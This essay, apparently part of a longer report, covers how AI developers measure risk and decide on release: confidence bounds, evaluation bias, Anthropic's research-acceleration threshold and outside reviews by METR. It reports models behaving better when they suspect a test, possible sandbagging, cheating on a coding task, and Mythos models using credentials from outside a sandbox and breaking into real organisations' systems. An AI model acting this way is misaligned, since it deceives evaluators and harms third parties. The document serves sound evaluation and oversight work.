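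A model that never learned something dangerous is harder to misuse than one that learned it and then learned to refuse. For example, a developer might leave certain biological research out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model. Evaluators could measure the benefit by giving skilled testers the same budget to restore the ability in a model trained without the material and in one trained on everything. The release decision depends on the residual rate measured after the testers' attempts, which may rise over time as retraining gets cheaper.

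Hosted models share some of this risk because their weights could be stolen. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its security to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and says that no leading developer can stop those state hackers. A hosted model's residual rate applies only if its weights are not stolen. For an attacker who could steal them, the relevant rate is the one without removable safeguards.

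## Can the measurement be trusted if a model recognises the test?

The measurement can be trusted only in part, because a confidence bound covers sampling error but not bias. Sampling error comes from which trials the evaluators happened to run, so it shrinks as they run more. Bias pushes the results of many trials in the same direction, and running more trials doesn't reduce it.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real cases but in only 0.5% of test cases, because it behaves better when it recognises a test. It should fail under a 2% limit. But it would have a 47% chance of passing a test of 149 trials that allows no harmful results, and a more than 99% chance of passing a test of 1,000 trials that allows up to 12. Extra trials normally make only safe models more likely to pass, but with this much bias they make a dangerous model nearly certain to pass.

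Some biases make a model look more dangerous than it is, which delays its release. Evaluators therefore need to know the direction of each bias as well as its size.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. This judgement may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity, which researchers can partly read with interpretability tools. It matters to a release decision only if it changes how the model behaves.

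Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, in a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach) that the company had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

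The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Other companies' models do this too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same research.

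*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of how much knowing it is being tested can change a model's behaviour. A researcher put Claude models in a honeypot, a situation built to tempt a model into misbehaving, then added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, without the line | With the line |
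|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. The experiment used one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The honeypot was also obvious, so Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line, in which case even the 34% figure is too low. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot.

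Awareness of being tested can also raise a measured rate, if a model concludes that nothing in the test is real. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In these simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

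Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such results as important evidence, even though a developer might want to discard them because the model believed nobody would get hurt. Their advice seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake during a test can make the same mistake in real use.

### What a rate of 3.1% can mean

Let a be the share of trials in which awareness affects what the model does, r₁ the rate of bad behaviour in those trials, and r₀ the rate in the rest. Then:

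measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If awareness makes no difference, r₁ and r₀ are equal and 3.1% is a fair estimate for scenarios of this kind. At the other extreme, suppose Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in 96% of trials and never misbehaves in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 4% of trials, where the rate is 3.1/4, or about 78%.

That extreme is unlikely. The two percentages come from different tests, and a model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic has. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for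 Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If *a* is 43%, r₀ is at most about 5.4%.

How much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% awareness could explain depends heavily on which figure is nearer the truth. If Mythos 5.2 behaved as badly as Mythos 5 whenever awareness played no part, awareness would have to suppress the behaviour in 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down to 3.1%. An a of 96% is just high enough for that, but 43% is far too low. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2 with less awareness, which also suggests that better training explains a good part of the improvement. However, the 43% comes from the audit, not the sandbox test, and the tools may miss some awareness. cheema complains that the system card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

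Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model in their studies of the July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that believed the lowered score would choose safeguards that were too weak. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of a late-2025 AISI report, models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence that they tried to spontaneously. That evidence is a year old and concerns weaker models. In its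 August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

Researchers study detection through auditing games, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding something and another tries to find out which are. AISI ran such a game in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Evaluators can also train the suspect model briefly on correct solutions. If its score jumps, it probably had the ability already. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that this might work for known kinds of software vulnerability. The method fails for kinds that no human has discovered, since nobody can write the training examples.

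Weak elicitation produces the same error without any deception. For example, better tools and repeated attempts raised a model's score on hacking tasks from 5% to 100%. Evaluators can look for this bias by giving another team more time and better tools and seeing whether the score is still rising. A score that has levelled off is only weak reassurance, because the second team may have run out of ideas. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from material in the conversation. They also thought later models might need less help from outside tools, because developers would train them to work as agents, but they called this prediction very uncertain. If they were right, this bias should be smaller now than it was in 2024.

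### Unrealistic, leaked and saturated tests

Unrealistic scenarios can make an estimate too high or too low. A model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a sample will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but a real network may be better defended than the test, or may offer an easier route that the evaluators never considered. Evaluators can look for such gaps by comparing their scenarios with real incidents, or by asking a separate team to build its own test.

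Leaked test items usually raise capability scores, which overstates the risk under a rule that limits ability. Under a rule that limits harmful answers, leaks can understate the risk, because the model may have learned to refuse exactly the requests in the test. Evaluators can check for this by writing new requests of the same kind. If a model answers 1% of the old harmful requests and 4% of the new ones, and the difference is too large to be chance, the old score is no longer usable.

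A test is saturated when models already score near the maximum, so it understates any further gain. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's results on a test in which models try to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% without its safeguards and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, about a tenth more. In Mozilla's own scans of the Firefox browser, where there is no fixed maximum, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. The two comparisons use different older models, but no future model can double a score of 89.6% on the first test.

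Evaluators can usually spot saturation because several models score near the top. Choosing a replacement measure is harder. In Anthropic's biology trials of Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. That measure has little room left to rise, so a more useful one may be the time needed to reproduce the work without the model, which has no ceiling. Graders estimated this at 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's higher biological threshold, but he asks what number would have. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. An open-ended measure still needs a limit set beforehand.

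### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests look like real work. A developer could build scenarios from real sessions, with users' permission and private details removed, and change only what is needed to tempt the model to misbehave. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that tools in the test have to return realistic responses and data, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. Evaluators could then check the scenarios by mixing test transcripts with real ones and asking the model to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, it is less likely to recognise the test while working, though it could also be answering badly on purpose to hide its awareness.

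Full realism can be dangerous, as the July incident showed. AISI had allowed internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of the tests. These changes make the tests safer but less realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in some of the company's own tests, an evaluation partner's set-up described the environment to Claude models as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the open internet. In four incidents, the models broke into other organisations' systems.

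Evaluators can also keep the test the same and suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers both measuring awareness that the model doesn't voice and inhibiting the internal representations of it. If a model misbehaves in 2% of trials normally and 6% with those representations suppressed, the gap of four percentage points is a rough estimate of the bias. It is rough because the suppression may be incomplete, or may disturb other parts of the model that prevent misbehaviour.

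For misuse, stronger elicitation means that evaluators have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, which they can also fine-tune. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Even with them, evaluators might not match a hostile state, whose skills are secret.

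### Comparing rates before and after release

Monitoring real use provides a check that no test can replace. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of test trials, and the developer then finds misbehaviour in 150 of 10,000 real sessions of the same kind, or 1.5%. The test understated the rate by a factor of three, and the developer can allow for that when testing the next model.

To compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, the developer has to use the same definition of the behaviour, the same grader and similar situations. A rate per session would be misleading if every test scenario contained a temptation and only one real session in a thousand did. It also helps to measure how often the model suspects a test during real use. A model that is just as suspicious in real use as in tests may behave just as well there, so the bias depends on the difference in suspicion.

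Finding the bad cases is the harder problem. AISI checked a monitor for cheating against examples that people had identified by hand, but still treats the reported rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Anthropic's search for incidents like the four break-ins began with about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million, sent 9.2 million to a second stage, and found no further cases as serious. If a monitor catches only a third of cases, a real rate of 1.5% will appear as 0.5%, and the developer will wrongly conclude that its test was accurate.

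The comparison also comes too late to inform the release decision, unless the developer first releases the model to a small group of users and can still withdraw it.

### A bias allowance

A developer that can't remove a bias can make room for it in the release rule:

Release only if f × U < L

Here f is the assumed ratio of the behaviour's rate in real use to its rate in the test. The model in the invented hospital profile had an upper bound of 1.8% and a limit of 2%, so it would fail with any f above about 1.1. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the line about a benchmark. With f = 5, a 2% limit requires an upper bound below 0.4%, which takes about 750 clean trials instead of 149.

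A stricter version counts only the trials in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If it showed suspicion in 96% of trials, evaluators would need to run about 3,700 to get 149 that count. Even those 149 might be poor evidence, because the scenarios that raised no suspicion may be the ones that gave the model little reason to misbehave.

No experiment yet supports a precise value of f, and a value measured from cheating on programming tasks may be quite wrong for biological weapons. A multiplier of this size would also not correct for a model that behaves perfectly in tests and badly everywhere else. Because the choice of f is a judgement, the developer should set it before testing, like the limit, and publish it in the risk profile.

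### Can a test show that danger is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a computer during a test, for example, the evaluators may have used poor prompts or the model may have held back. Similarly, they argue that honeypots can catch a misaligned model but can't provide robust evidence that a model is aligned. In their view, more thorough testing of the current kind won't overcome these limits.

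The upper bound U limits how often a behaviour occurs under the conditions of the test. To make a claim about behaviour outside the test, a developer has to add assumptions. It might say that if attackers are no more skilled than the testers, and if the model misbehaves at most five times as often when it doesn't suspect a test, then the model's harm rate is below 2% at 95% confidence. Others can then challenge a specific assumption, for example by finding a better jailbreak. Barnett and Thiergart propose in *Declare and Justify* that developers be required to disclose their assumptions, though they saw no clear way to justify those assumptions for systems that act on their own.

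Anthropic's August 2026 risk report attempts such an argument about misalignment. It bases its case on explicit claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. It also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tested that case for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say they changed none of their conclusions.

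Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion, outsiders could not have seen how much it depended on the models' limits. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so the company will need better evidence about how its models behave when they don't suspect a test.

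## What should happen when the estimate lies close to the limit?

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it produces harmful results in fewer than 2% of trials, and a test of 1,000 independent trials produces 17 harmful results. The observed rate is 1.7%, the upper confidence bound is about 2.5%, and the lower confidence bound (the lowest rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence) is about 1.1%. The test hasn't shown whether the model's true rate is below the limit, so the decision depends on which of these three numbers the developer compares with the limit.

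A developer that acts on the point estimate, here the observed rate of 1.7%, releases the model because that is below the 2% limit. If it acts on the upper bound, as the release rule requires, it holds the model back because the true rate could be 2.5%. If it acts on the lower bound, it holds a model back only when even that bound is above the limit, so it would release this model, and would still release it if the test had produced 28 harmful results.

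### Two kinds of mistake

A false pass is the release of a model whose true rate is at or above the limit. A false fail is a decision to hold back a model whose true rate is below it. With 1,000 trials and a 2% limit, a developer would release a model this often:

| True rate | Acting on the upper bound (up to 12 harmful results) | Acting on the point estimate (up to 19) | Acting on the lower bound (up to 28) |
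|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1.5% | 27% | 88% | over 99% |
| 2% (the limit) | 4% | 47% | 97% |
| 3% | under 1% | 2% | 40% |

If the upper bound of the estimate must fall below the limit, the developer bears the burden of proof. A model with a true rate of 3% is then almost never released, but an acceptable model with a true rate of 1.5% is withheld 73% of the time. If only the lower bound must fall below the limit, the burden moves to whoever thinks the model is dangerous, and the 3% model is released 40% of the time. Using the point estimate favours neither side, so a model exactly at the limit has a roughly even chance of release.

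The choice of rule also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. Under the lower-bound rule, the developer gains by testing as little as possible. A model could produce two harmful results in 20 trials, a rate of 10%, and still pass a 2% limit. The point-estimate rule has a milder form of the same problem, because a model with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of producing no harmful results in 20 trials. Under the upper-bound rule, no model can pass a 2% limit with fewer than 149 trials.

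Which rule is best depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a false pass does F times as much damage as a false fail, a developer that wants to minimise the expected damage should release only if:

probability that the model is over the limit < 1 / (1 + F)

If wrongly releasing a model is 19 times worse than wrongly delaying it (F = 19), the model should be released only if it has less than a 5% chance of being over the limit. This roughly means that the 95% upper bound must be below the limit. With F = 1, the cut-off is 50%, which roughly means that the point estimate must be below the limit. The lower-bound rule makes sense only if you think wrongly delaying a model is 19 times worse than wrongly releasing it. That might be true for a limit on rude answers, but it is hard to defend for help with biological weapons, where even F = 19 may be too low.

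### Release, hold or keep testing

After the first set of results, a developer could release the model if the upper bound is below the limit, hold it back if the lower bound is above the limit, and otherwise limit access to a restricted group while it gathers more evidence. In the example, the developer would release a model with 12 or fewer harmful results and hold back one with 29 or more. The model with 17 would go to the restricted group.

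That group might be a few thousand vetted customers whose use the developer logs and whose access it can cut off. Their requests would be more realistic than test scenarios, but vetted customers don't represent attackers well, so the developer would still need skilled testers to attack the system.

The main drawback is that delays would be common. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would land in the middle category 73% of the time, and one exactly at the limit would land there 93% of the time. Getting out of that category can take a lot of testing. A model with a true rate of 1.8% would need about 29,000 independent trials to have an 80% chance of passing. If the developer checks the results more than once, it also has to divide the permitted error among those checks, as in other sequential tests.

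Restricted access can also become general release in practice. A developer that earns money from vetted customers has a reason to keep approving more of them and little reason to finish the tests. The rule therefore needs a cap on the number of users and a deadline after which a model that hasn't passed counts as having failed. Restricted access is barely an option for downloadable weights, since one user could leak the file.

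It also doesn't help much with dangers that arise inside the company, where staff may already be using the model heavily. The best-documented recent case of an estimate near a limit involves such a danger.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

AI that speeds up AI research could make dangerous abilities arrive before developers and governments are ready for them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a capability threshold for this. The threshold is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions.

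The policy's first condition is that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities. The new rate must be twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. The second condition is that the doubling plausibly comes in substantial part from automated research, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy sets no confidence level for either condition.

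Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computation triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make training nine times as effective. At double the rate, training would become 81 times as effective in a year. If computation still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, a gain that would take three years at their old pace.

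The researchers themselves would have to speed up even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without more computation then requires nine times (three squared) as much effective labour. She adds that easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace, and puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster. The polls are very loose evidence, but they illustrate how far the speed-up researchers report can differ from the speed-up in algorithmic progress.

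Anthropic's risk report of 14 August covered the period to 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an unpublished version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

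That criticism seems fair. The public statement was true of the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. The review also found it plausible that the company had already crossed what METR calls its early-warning threshold.

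METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this partly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

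That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), attributes the rise since then to the inclusion of Anthropic's recent internal models. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

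Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a filing called an S-1. In early November, the company said in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

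### The three rules applied

A high number is the dangerous result here. A company acting on the upper bound would treat the threshold as crossed if that bound was 2 or more, while one acting on the lower bound would do so only if the lower bound was 2 or more.

| Evidence | Estimate | Range | Point estimate | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator in the August report | 1.97 | – | Not crossed | Almost certainly crossed | Not crossed |
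| METR's main benchmark analysis, November | About 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 | Roughly 1.3 to 3 | On the line | Crossed | Not crossed |

The August indicator has no range in the table, but any upper bound more than 1.5% above 1.97 exceeds 2. METR's overall range covers values that would not have surprised its staff, so it lacks the guarantee of a confidence interval. Even so, the evidence changed little between August and November relative to its uncertainty, and the answer depends almost entirely on the rule.

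Anthropic's wording mixes the rules. "Observe" reads most naturally as referring to a point estimate. "Plausible", which applies to the cause of the doubling, is a much weaker standard, and METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration easily meets it. (On a strict reading, AI would be responsible for a factor of only 1.8, which is 80% of the way from 1 to 2.) "Expect" lets the company act on a forecast before the data are conclusive, which is sensible for a warning, but the policy doesn't say how confident the company must be in the forecast.

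The three-way rule would have called for more evidence, since every range in the table includes 2. But this evidence is slow to gather, because each new point on a trend in capabilities requires a new model. By contrast, evaluators measuring how often a model answers a dangerous request can run another thousand trials overnight. If the acceleration is real, the danger also grows while evaluators wait. Restricting customers' access would do little to reduce it, because the models speed up research inside the company.

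A false alarm would have had modest consequences. Meeting this threshold doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from developing or releasing a model, and Anthropic promises to delay either one only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Its firm obligation is to obtain a full external review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and that it has significantly redacted. When a false alarm leads to a review and a missed crossing leaves outsiders unaware of a fast-growing risk, F is large and the upper bound is the better guide. On that reasoning, Anthropic had enough evidence in August to treat the threshold as crossed.

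Anthropic's policy requires the review when a risk report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic eventually said it met the threshold largely because of models it hadn't yet built, so it could argue that no existing model triggers the requirement. A better-drafted threshold would specify what happens when a company meets it based on a forecast of future models.

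### When may a developer change the limit?

A company whose result is near a limit could change the limit instead of acting on the result. Anthropic revised the wording of its thresholds three times between April and July 2026 and gave reasons worth taking seriously.

In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version tracked the threat better. The threshold now applies to a model that can replace scarce human experts. Such a model would let a well-funded team design and deploy a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, when the same team with only the best AI models of 2023 would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The fixed 2023 baseline is a strength because it keeps each new model from making the next one look less significant. But the wording doesn't specify which test result would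 count as crossing the threshold. The policy's change log gives the reason for the revision in one line and omits the old text, so readers have to find the earlier version and compare the two.

The July revision concerned the acceleration threshold. Anthropic had been discussing what to do if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, tools that doubled it would only restore that pace. Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. It added that the threshold is meant to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself and has "proven difficult to operationalize".

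This reason is coherent and would apply to any company's models, but the timing is awkward. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date of a risk report that found the company just short of a factor of two. That factor also seems to be the kind that Anthropic had just distinguished from the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing the threshold, and the August report has sections on both revised thresholds. But outsiders can't rule it out, because they don't know which results the company had seen by early July.

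The commentator thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects a company to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it was technically below it. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

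That is a good default for a decision already under way. A developer that can choose between two reasonable definitions after seeing the results gets two chances to pass, much like one that tests several versions of a model and reports the best. The choice would be hard to spot because each definition looks sensible on its own.

Thresholds should still be open to revision, because one that measures the wrong thing can let a dangerous model through or delay a harmless one. A revision is legitimate if the developer can give a reason for it that has nothing to do with the model about to be judged. The developer should publish the old and new wording together and report the next result under both. If the two disagree, the stricter one should govern any decision for which testing has already begun, so a stricter limit could take effect at once but a looser one would have to wait for the next model.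 Approval by someone who doesn't gain from the release would also help. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

### Checking a result that outsiders can't see

An estimate near a limit needs more checking than one far from it, since a small error can reverse the decision. METR had unusually good access for its November assessment. Over 11 weeks, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. But it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

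Readers saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still had to ask readers to trust its judgement more than it would have liked. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

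Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could speed up its rivals too. But a developer that controls the evidence can also redact whatever is embarrassing. The policy addresses this by having outside reviewers read a nearly complete report and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. But it requires this review only when the redactions are significant and a model has crossed the acceleration threshold, and both judgements are made within Anthropic's own governance. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

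A regulator could treat secret evidence of safety differently from secret evidence of danger. Someone independent should have to see evidence that a model is safe before the developer can count it towards the upper bound. Evidence of danger can stay secret without weakening the rule, because it only makes the developer more cautious.

METR's work for Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms of a review can vary:

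| Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February risk report | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Mythos 5.1 before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of API access | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
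| Acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; did so extensively |

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text, so the edits may not have changed its meaning. But readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, whereas a marked redaction at least shows where text was removed.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of its automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could soon replace an entry-level researcher. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the outside organization METR, points out that the lowest possible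 answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly said so, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only with people whose answers imply danger can only lower the number of such answers. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model required stricter safeguards.

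METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, based on METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey. It also warned that ruling out full automation did not rule out a dramatic acceleration with humans still in charge. Six months later, Anthropic declared its threshold met on grounds of acceleration.

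Such criticism often has no visible effect on what companies do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings of significant risk in identifiable models or companies. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented use in policy, but only one led to binding action.

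The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company may fix a problem without announcing it or crediting whoever found it. The study also can't show how many releases would have gone differently without outside testing. Still, if developers routinely changed their decisions because of outside findings, more of them would probably say so, since it would make them look responsible.

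Timing is part of the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguard configuration, and that companies have no obligation to heed such evaluators. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came out months after the models they covered were in use. Its review of the July models appeared almost four months after the report's cut-off date. At twice the old pace, progress over that period would equal nearly eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

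When a result is near the limit, an outside reviewer has to check it before the release decision. A release condition could keep the model under restricted access until a reviewer with the full evidence has recalculated the bound. It could also state in advance that the developer must hold the model back if the reviewer's bound is above the limit. The reviewer would need a deadline so that a slow review doesn't become an indefinite ban.

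## How do company frameworks and laws decide on release now?

Company executives still decide mainly by judgement. They look at evidence about a model's dangerous abilities, consider whether its safeguards are good enough, and approve the release or hold it back. Of the five developers compared below, only xAI set a numerical limit on how often a released model may do something harmful. Laws in Europe, California and New York require companies to explain how they decide, but let them choose the acceptable level of risk.

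### Five company policies

Developers rewrite their safety frameworks often (Anthropic's has had nine versions since September 2023), so the comparison holds only for the versions named.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 | 1.1, February 2025 | August 2025 |
| What triggers action | Four capability thresholds | High or Critical capability in three fields | "Critical capability levels" | How much a model adds to listed catastrophes | Test results |
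| Number that blocks release | None | None | None | None | 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 |
| Uncertainty | Judgement | Judgement, with a cautious upper estimate if a model may be sandbagging | Alert thresholds below the level of concern | Judgement | Not in the criteria |
| Evidence on safeguards | Effectiveness discussed in risk reports | Safeguards report | Safety case | Assessment of remaining risk | Answer rate of the system |
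| Published | Redacted risk reports, system cards | Findings with each frontier release | Model cards, safety reports | Model cards, papers | Model cards |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | Senior leaders | The company |

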